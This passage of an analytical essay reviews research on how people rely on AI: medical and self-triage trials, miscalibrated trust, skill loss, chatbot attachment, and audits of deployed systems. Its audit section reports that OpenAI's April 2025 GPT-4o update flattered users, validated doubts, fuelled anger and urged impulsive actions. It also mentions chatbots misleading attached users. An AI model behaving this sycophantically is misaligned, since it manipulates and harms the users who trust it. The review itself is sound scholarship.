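Members of the public have less knowledge to test medical advice against. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a German trial of self-triage, in which people decide whether symptoms call for emergency care, an ordinary appointment or self-care. The 600 participants, who had no medical training, each read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose one of the three options. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app built to assess symptoms, and chose again.

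Users' accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, going from 54.8 to 54.2 per cent. Ada alone gets 19 of the 27 cases right (70 per cent), so its users gained about two-thirds of what they would have gained by always following its advice.

The researchers had entered the full description into both systems, so participants did not have to ask either one anything. The shortfall with Ada therefore arose after the advice appeared. At home, people must also decide what to mention, and someone who leaves out a fever may get advice that fits the symptoms they entered but not their actual condition. The trial could not measure the effect of such omissions, so it may understate the gap between a system's own score and its users' score.

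ChatGPT mostly pushed people towards caution. Of those who changed their minds after reading its advice, 39 chose more urgent care and 11 chose less urgent care. Participants recognised only 8.1 per cent of the cases suited to self-care, half as many as before the advice. They recognised more of the emergencies (90.9 per cent, up from 68.2), though too few people assessed an emergency for that rise to be conclusive. Accuracy scores give an unnecessary appointment and a missed emergency equal weight, though most patients would consider the missed emergency worse.

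The researchers also interviewed 24 people as they used the systems. One had been fairly sure that the symptoms were not urgent, until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. This confused the participant, who would now go to a doctor. Someone in that position has given up on evaluating the system's answer rather than accepted it.

Kopka and colleagues also give rates for how often people followed right and wrong advice, but I would not rely on them because the counts do not fit the rest of the results. They report that 170 Ada users started with a wrong answer and received right advice, but only about 141 of the 301 started with a wrong answer. The before-and-after figures do not depend on those rates.

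Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good system. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors with access to GPT-4 to doctors with only conventional resources. Access made no significant difference to diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on the same cases by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which doctors with a language model outperformed doctors without one but did not reliably outperform the model alone.

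### Confidence without accuracy

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge an answer by how it reads when they cannot check it. They showed 301 Americans questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Many of the questions required specialist knowledge, so participants had to rely mostly on the explanation.

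The researchers also extracted the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. Users normally never see this figure. In an illustration from the paper, the model gives its answer 46 per cent, while a person who reads the explanation gives the same answer 95 per cent.

Steyvers and colleagues distinguish two ways in which readers can be worse than a model at judging its answers. Suppose 55 of 100 answers are right. A reader who gives every answer an 80 per cent chance of being right is overconfident by 25 points, which is a failure of calibration. A reader who gives every answer a 55 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated on average but cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones, which is a failure of discrimination. Participants did worse than the models in both respects. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did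 not improve accuracy.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) measured how confident people were in their own fact-checking verdicts. Users without help had little confidence. Users who saw retrieved evidence or a model's explanation were highly confident when they judged correctly, but their confidence also averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they were wrong.

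People can also misjudge how much a tool is helping them. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether each task allowed AI tools. The developers expected the tools to make them 24 per cent faster. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, but afterwards believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

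A follow-up that METR reported in February 2026 pointed towards a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because some developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Those may well be the tasks where AI helps most. The earlier slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The developers' mistaken impression of their own speed could still occur with current tools, because better tools do not by themselves make people better at judging how long work takes or when to check it.

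### Trusting too little

The evidence so far mostly concerns people who trust a machine too much, but the opposite error is also common. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. They found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors were less willing to use it than people who had not seen it forecast, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. The two tendencies are compatible, because a person may follow a machine while its errors go unnoticed and abandon it after an obvious one.

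Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, from medicine and other fields, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI outperformed people alone in 85 per cent of the studies. The average gain was a moderate 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). But the combination did slightly worse, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two did better alone.

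One trial is detailed enough to show where the loss comes from. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own answers. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

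| Who answers | Right answers out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors after seeing the model's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| The model alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| A perfect judge of when to follow the model | 692 | 94.0% |

The doctors fell 84 answers short of the perfect judge. In 61 cases, they started with a wrong answer and did not take the model's correct advice. In 17, they gave up a right answer when the model was wrong. In the other six, they gave up a right answer that the model shared. The doctors therefore lost over three times as many answers by trusting the model too little as by trusting it too much.

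Whether the advice helps the doctors overall depends on its quality. The model alone was right 171 times, and the doctor alone 48 times. If those numbers were swapped and the doctors changed their minds at the same rates, they would gain about 31 correct answers and lose about 61, so they would do better without the model.

Under-reliance also occurs in practice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports an expert panel's review of 1,000 outputs in which a language model had raised a red alert about a clinician's notes. The panel rated 92 per cent of the outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of these encounters, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent, and the panel considered 71.6 per cent of their decisions unjustified. Some of these refusals may have been more reasonable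 than the panel judged, because a panel working from records may not know that the clinic had run out of a drug or that the patient had refused a test.

### Remedies and their costs

A useful remedy for over-reliance has to help people tell good advice from bad. Making them more suspicious of all advice would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

Showing a model's uncertainty can help people judge whether its answers are right. When Steyvers and colleagues began a model's explanations with words that matched its confidence, readers estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be correct and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The change is easy to make, but it requires a model whose confidence tracks its accuracy. If a model assigns high confidence to wrong answers, wording that matches that confidence will mislead readers.

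*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a stronger signal. Seventy-two doctors trained in using AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The researchers averaged the ratings from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

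Since the doctors saw the benchmark figure and the traffic lights together, the trial can't show which of them helped. The planted errors were probably also easy for the lights to flag, because other models have no particular tendency to repeat a wrong diagnosis that a researcher has substituted for a right one. But a case hard enough to make ChatGPT err on its own may mislead the other three models too, and the doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong answer. The lights also require running three more models for each recommendation.

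Explanations don't always help, and their format seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, either alone or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help. A bare diagnosis and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave no significant improvement.

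When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists repeated it 63 to 80 per cent of the time if they saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses, 25 to 31 per cent if they saw only the one diagnosis, and 30 per cent if they saw GPT-4's reasoning. This is surprising because doctors use such lists to keep their minds open. Perhaps a list looks like the work of someone who has already considered the alternatives.

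The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also had better advice, which makes the advantage of that format less certain. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned in steps, but when it listed possible diagnoses, its top one was right in only 65 per cent. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also removed many of the cases where help could have made a difference.

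Cited sources, like explanations, can mislead even a doctor who reads them conscientiously. Chanda and colleagues asked their doctors to judge whether each cited source supported the model's answer. When the doctors were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they saw some. Support was still a useful guide overall, because the model was right far more often when its sources supported its answer. The numbers are small, and the study did not assign support at random, so the wrong answers that looked well supported may also have come from harder questions.

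Making people answer before they see the advice gives them something to compare it with. Chanda and colleagues and Kopka and colleagues both used this order, and the dermatology doctors still gave up about a third of their right answers when the model contradicted them. A 2026 trial, which *AI Consilium* summarises, compared giving doctors the AI's view as a first opinion with giving it as a second one. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources. Answering first leaves a record of what the doctor thought and may help keep her in practice, but she has to do the whole diagnosis before the system can save her any work. A hospital that bought the system to shorten appointments will be tempted to stop requiring doctors to answer first.

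## Studies over weeks and months: lost skill and emotional dependence

A 75-minute trial can show whether a doctor follows a wrong suggestion, but not whether a year of good suggestions would leave her worse at diagnosis or unwilling to work without them. To find that out, researchers have to take the tool away and test what people can still do, or follow them for long enough to see whether they become attached to it.

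People can only lose a skill they already had, so a study of skill loss has to compare the same people before and after they used a tool, ideally alongside similar people who never used it. Beginners who use the tool from the first day may never acquire the skill, so a study should compare them with beginners who practised without it.

### Learning with an assistant

The randomised evidence on skill is mostly about beginners. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. One version, GPT Base, worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other, GPT Tutor, had prompts designed to protect learning. Compared with students who practised without AI, those with GPT Base earned practice grades 48 per cent higher, and those with GPT Tutor 127 per cent higher. (If nobody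 could score above full marks, a rise of 127 per cent means that the students without AI averaged under 44 per cent, so the problems were hard for them.)

When the researchers then took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of the harm, but its users still fell far short of the advantage they had shown in practice.

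A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have judged both versions of the chatbot a success. Practice grades usually track learning because students earn them by working the problems out, but the chatbot let students earn them without doing so. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that immediate success at a task can hide lasting misconceptions and excessive dependence. Students who used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

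The students learned less from the same problems than their classmates did, but they had not forgotten any mathematics they already knew. A June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, provides similar evidence. FutureEd notes that the paper has not been peer reviewed and does not settle how much AI harms schoolwork.

Adults learning on the job can fall behind in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes and could search the web. Half could also ask GPT-4o, which could produce the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

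The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper gives 17 per cent. They were not significantly faster either. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that anyone supervising AI-written code needs. Shen and Tamkin trace this to the mistakes people made while working. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with it. Some of those errors help programmers learn a central idea, such as the warning that appears when a programmer starts an operation and forgets to make the program wait for it.

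Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
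| Had it write the code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The table doesn't justify telling everyone to ask follow-up questions, because the top score comes from only two people and all the participants chose their own way of working. Someone curious enough to ask how a finished program works might have learned more under any conditions. GPT Tutor is better evidence that how people use AI matters, because the researchers decided which version each student had.

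The whole experiment took about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately, so the quiz could not measure what participants remembered a month later. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They worked for a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn the library than an employee who will need it again next week.

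Keeping people from using AI was difficult. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, the researchers explicitly warned the no-AI group against using it, but about 25 per cent still did. Perhaps they found it hard to work without AI, like the developers who withheld tasks from METR's trial, or perhaps they wanted to be paid sooner.

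### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

It is harder to establish whether experts lose a skill they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

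At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (648 examinations), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they had already acquired the skill before the software arrived.

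All four centres adopted the software within three weeks of one another, and the study had no centres that went without it, so the effect of anything else that changed that winter would look like an effect of AI. For example, patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex did not shrink the drop. The odds of finding an adenoma were 27 per cent lower in the raw figures and 31 per cent lower after the adjustment.

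The researchers could adjust only for what they had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could affect detection considerably. She also found it unclear whether the later patients examined without the software had been chosen at random.

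Omer Ahmad of University College London, in a comment quoted by Scimex, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". The study's design doesn't support so strong a claim. It shows only that the drop followed the introduction of the software, and even if the software caused it, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk spoke of "a genuine change in behavior", which seems more accurate. In three months, doctors are more likely to have got into the habit of looking less carefully than to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Zhou cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy videos when such software was on.

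If the doctors had only fallen into a habit of looking less widely, it should fade after a few weeks without the software, or as soon as a colleague points it out, while a lost skill would take retraining. Under either explanation, some patients' adenomas go unseen in the meantime. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and the doctors found eight cancers in the later period against six in the earlier one. These numbers are too small to rule out a real effect on serious disease.

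Satellite navigation has been in everyday use for longer. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers on navigation tasks in a virtual environment. Drivers who had relied more on satellite navigation over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Thirteen of them returned three years later, and those who had used it more in the meantime had declined more steeply. The heavier users had not rated their own sense of direction as poor, which suggests that they lost skill through using the device, rather than using it more because they were poor navigators. The evidence is still correlational, and the study followed only thirteen drivers over time.

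No study has yet measured the effect on whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is difficult. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people, but mostly show them using skills they already have. The paper therefore does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

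### Attachment to a chatbot

Researchers can test for lost skill with an exam, but they have no such test for emotional dependence, so studies of it mostly rely on self-reports.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, a four-week study of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers assigned each participant to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to conversations that were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of AI. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

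Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the outcomes. The trial therefore doesn't show that a plainer voice protects users or that an engaging one makes them dependent. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they used.

The researchers assigned the voice and the type of conversation but left the amount of use largely to the participants, so the second finding does not show that chatbots make people lonely. For example, people who start at 8 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 10 might talk to the chatbot for an hour a day, while people who start at 4 talk for five minutes. If the chatbot brings the heavy users down to 7 and does nothing for the others, the heavy users are the only ones it helped, but they are still much lonelier than the others at the end.

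Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but it is harder to adjust for events during the trial, such as a break-up in the second week, which could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. The same caution applies to the trial's finding that people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it were also more dependent on it. Heavy use may well do harm, and loneliness and heavy use may make each other worse. To find out, a trial would have to assign people different amounts of use, including none, but every participant in this one had a chatbot.

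*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 participants either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. This is reassuring about light use, but the study did not test heavy use, such as talking to a companion late into every night.

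There is also evidence of benefit. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports on users of Replika, an app marketed as a "friend who always listens". In a four-week trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025), adults with depression or anxiety who used Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, saw their symptoms improve more than similar adults on a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so part of the difference may come from expectation or attention. The research team also supervised the conversations, which nobody does for an ordinary companion app.

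A chatbot can relieve a person's loneliness and also make them dependent on it. Someone who feels less lonely after each conversation has a good reason to come back, and coming back could mean that the support is working or that a problem is starting. A four-week study may be too short to tell which, especially if the harm comes from friendships that lapse slowly. More harm is possible when the chatbot also misleads the person who is attached to it, as happened in some conversations that turned delusional.

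### When dependence is harmless

Few people can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which freed accountants from raw calculation to look for better tax strategies. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out that people also rely on one another's expertise, because nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject. They ask what would justify trusting AI in the same way, and their answer includes demonstrable competence and claims that people can test.

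Dependence does harm when the tool fails and nobody puts the failure right. Suppose a tool fails with probability f, and an uncorrected failure costs L. Somebody notices the failure with probability n, and having noticed, can do the job in time with probability s. The expected loss per use is then

f × L × (1 − n × s)

For a calculator, f is tiny. A dead battery is obvious, and there is another calculator on the phone, so n and s are both close to 1. The most likely failure is a mistyped number, and a person with a rough sense of the right answer will usually notice it. Someone who has lost that sense depends on the calculator more dangerously, although she uses it no more than anyone else.

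Losing a skill can lower both n and s, because people often need the skill to spot the failure as well as to fix it. In an invented example, a competent user notices 80 per cent of failures and can deal with 90 per cent of those, so she corrects 72 per cent and the other 28 per cent do damage. After years of relying on the tool, she notices 40 per cent and can deal with half of those, so 80 per cent do damage. The tool would now have to fail only about a third as often to do no more damage than before. Bainbridge found her plant operators in this position.

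How often people have to manage without the tool also matters. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which software of this kind raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If this gain is real, and the 6-point fall without the software is also real and caused by it, a clinic would find more adenomas overall as long as the software ran in more than about 43 per cent of examinations (6/(8.1 + 6) ≈ 0.43). If the software runs every day and seldom breaks down, the doctors' dependence on it does patients little harm. But if a doctor uses it at one hospital and also works at a second that can't afford it, more adenomas would be missed at the second hospital, where patients get none of the software's benefit.

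The 8.1 points may overstate the software's advantage. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the earlier trials may already have been used to the software, and so did worse than they otherwise would have on the examinations without it. If the true gain were 4 points, the clinic would need to use the software in 60 per cent of examinations for a net gain.

For some of the material, the test in the school trial was artificial, since an adult can simply open a chatbot, just as an adult can use a calculator for long division. But Bastani and colleagues note that generative AI makes mistakes and users must check its output, and a student who never learned the method cannot do that. Later topics also build on earlier ones, so a student who can't rearrange an equation will struggle to follow a chatbot's explanation of anything that requires it.

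A society can let most people forget a skill if enough others keep it and are within reach when needed. Most airline passengers cannot fly a plane, for example, but they are safe because someone in the cockpit can. This arrangement weakens if everyone entering a profession learns with the same tool. The shortage of skilled people might not show for decades, because those who trained before the tool arrived would still catch its errors, and the profession's output would look excellent until they retired. This is a conjecture, though the largest gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz was in finding errors, the skill those older colleagues would supply.

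The same reasoning applies to emotional dependence, where people may lose friendships instead of skill. A company can change a companion chatbot or shut it down without asking its users. Someone who talks to it every night would lose a pleasant habit if they also see friends, but would have nobody to call if their friendships have lapsed. Friendships can also take longer to rebuild than a skill takes to relearn.

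She might not have noticed them lapsing, either. People seek company partly because loneliness is unpleasant. If a chatbot relieves the feeling, she could see less and less of her friends while her score on a loneliness questionnaire improves. So Fang and colleagues were right to measure contact with real people separately from loneliness.

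## Audits of systems in everyday use

An audit compares a sample of a system's outputs with what its owners say the system is for, whereas the trials of companion chatbots measured changes in people. Auditors need a measure that the system is not already optimizing, and this is hard to find. For example, a feed that ranks items by clicks will score well if the auditor counts clicks, even if it fails at its stated purpose.

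### A score for medical need that predicted spending

American health systems offer some patients with complex needs extra appointments and a team of dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a widely used example. By industry estimates, software of this type scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

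The researchers had the program's inputs, its scores and its training target, which companies seldom show to outsiders. They also had the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The program used a year of insurance claims to give each patient a risk score for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for extra care and asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

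The stated goal was to predict health needs, so Black and White patients with the same score should later have been about equally ill on average. The researchers measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

The count includes only conditions that doctors have diagnosed, so it may miss illness in people who see doctors less often. The researchers therefore also compared blood tests and blood-pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

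The program did not use race as an input. The gap arose because the developers had trained it to predict total medical spending. It did that well for both groups: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty getting to a clinic, discrimination and mistrust of doctors. An accurate forecast of spending therefore ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients, and an auditor who compared the scores only with spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

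Spending was an understandable target, because the care programme existed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new programs on the same kind of data, each with a different target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each program scored highest, in records not used in training.

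| Training target | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that switched from the first target to the third would cover more illness and select nearly twice the proportion of Black patients, while still covering most of the spending covered under the first.

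The maker of the original program then repeated the audit on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the program instead predicted an index combining health and spending, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. The test used past records, and the researchers hoped to put an improved version into use later.

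The paper's best-known figure, a rise in the proportion of Black patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, is harder to interpret. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The simulation used patients' actual later health, which no program can know in advance, so the 26.7 per cent in the table is a better guide to what changing the target could achieve.

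Doctors helped decide who joined the programme and so could have corrected the scores, but their review did little to remove the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the figures do not measure the doctors' judgement alone.

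### What Twitter users said they wanted

Obermeyer and colleagues used medical records instead of spending as their standard. An auditor of a social media feed can use readers' own answers. Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).

A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had selected for each participant. The ranking favoured tweets that it predicted the person would engage with, for instance by replying or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed, to show what people would get from their choice of accounts alone. Participants rated the tweets from both sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

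Twitter's ranking picked tweets that were 0.47 standard deviations angrier. The political tweets it picked were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a company tests its feed to keep people coming back. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

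Even so, participants slightly preferred the tweets Twitter picked, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the chronological set only for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The audit therefore supports a complaint about political tweets, where what holds people's attention differs from what they say they want, but not the general complaint that engagement ranking shows people things they don't want. Twitter could not have seen this difference in its usage figures, because its internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking.

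Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from opponents. Readers' stated preferences are therefore another proxy, and a feed that follows them closely might leave readers hearing less from people who disagree with them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without a loss of tweets from opponents. However, they had only about twenty tweets per person to rearrange, and Twitter's ranking had chosen half of them.

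Participants rated each tweet immediately after reading it. To find out whether a feed changes attitudes for longer, researchers have to change what some users see for weeks. Guess and colleagues did this in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) by moving some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. They found no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side between two weeks and three months after the start.

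Both findings can be true. A reader may feel dislike on seeing an angry post and forget it within days. Milli and colleagues also point out that an experiment on some users leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. If people have learned to write angry posts because the ranking rewards them, someone who switches to a chronological feed will still see those posts from the accounts they follow. Measuring that effect would require changing the feed for everyone, or at least for whole communities.

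The Twitter audit has a similar weakness. Users tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so even their chronological feeds partly reflect past rankings. The null result concerns political hostility, so it doesn't show whether users of either feed were getting what they wanted.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

Outside auditors usually see a system only after its release. OpenAI described its pre-release checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a failed update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

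OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For its April 2025 update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

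The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for it. The company released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

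The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much they used the product. A flattering answer that gets a thumbs-up in training will tend to get one in the test too. The testers' impression, though vague, was better evidence than it seemed because they were judging the model by something other than its popularity.

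OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

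OpenAI published this account on 2 May, within a week of the withdrawal, and called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement compares the model with an otherwise identical one that had no thumbs-up signal, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed. The account is much better evidence about the company's checks. Williams and colleagues had produced a related fault with simulated users, but this one passed a large company's review and reached the public.

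### Scoring answers about the news

An auditor can test a chatbot or a search engine without the company's help by asking it questions and grading the replies. The resulting error rate depends on which questions the auditor asks and what counts as an error.

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest such audits with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs in 14 languages. Journalists marked more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and separation of opinion from fact.

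The EBU and BBC report that 45 per cent of AI-generated answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers. Some answers credited a broadcaster with a false claim it had never made. A fifth of all answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information (*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*).

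An answer that fails on any one criterion counts towards the 45 per cent, so adding a criterion can raise the figure but not lower it. If the four criteria were independent and answers failed each of them 14 per cent of the time, the total would be 45 per cent (1 − 0.86⁴ ≈ 0.45). The result therefore means that nearly half of answers had a significant issue, not that nearly half were false.

The rate also varied widely between products. Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35 per cent, if each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers. Results had been improving. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, an earlier BBC study found significant issues in 51 per cent of answers to questions about BBC news, and the later figure was 37 per cent.

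Journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant distorts a story their own newsroom reported. But they work for organisations that compete with assistants for readers, so they may grade the answers strictly. People who ask an assistant about a football score or a bus strike may see a different error rate from the one the broadcasters found.

### Summaries above the search results

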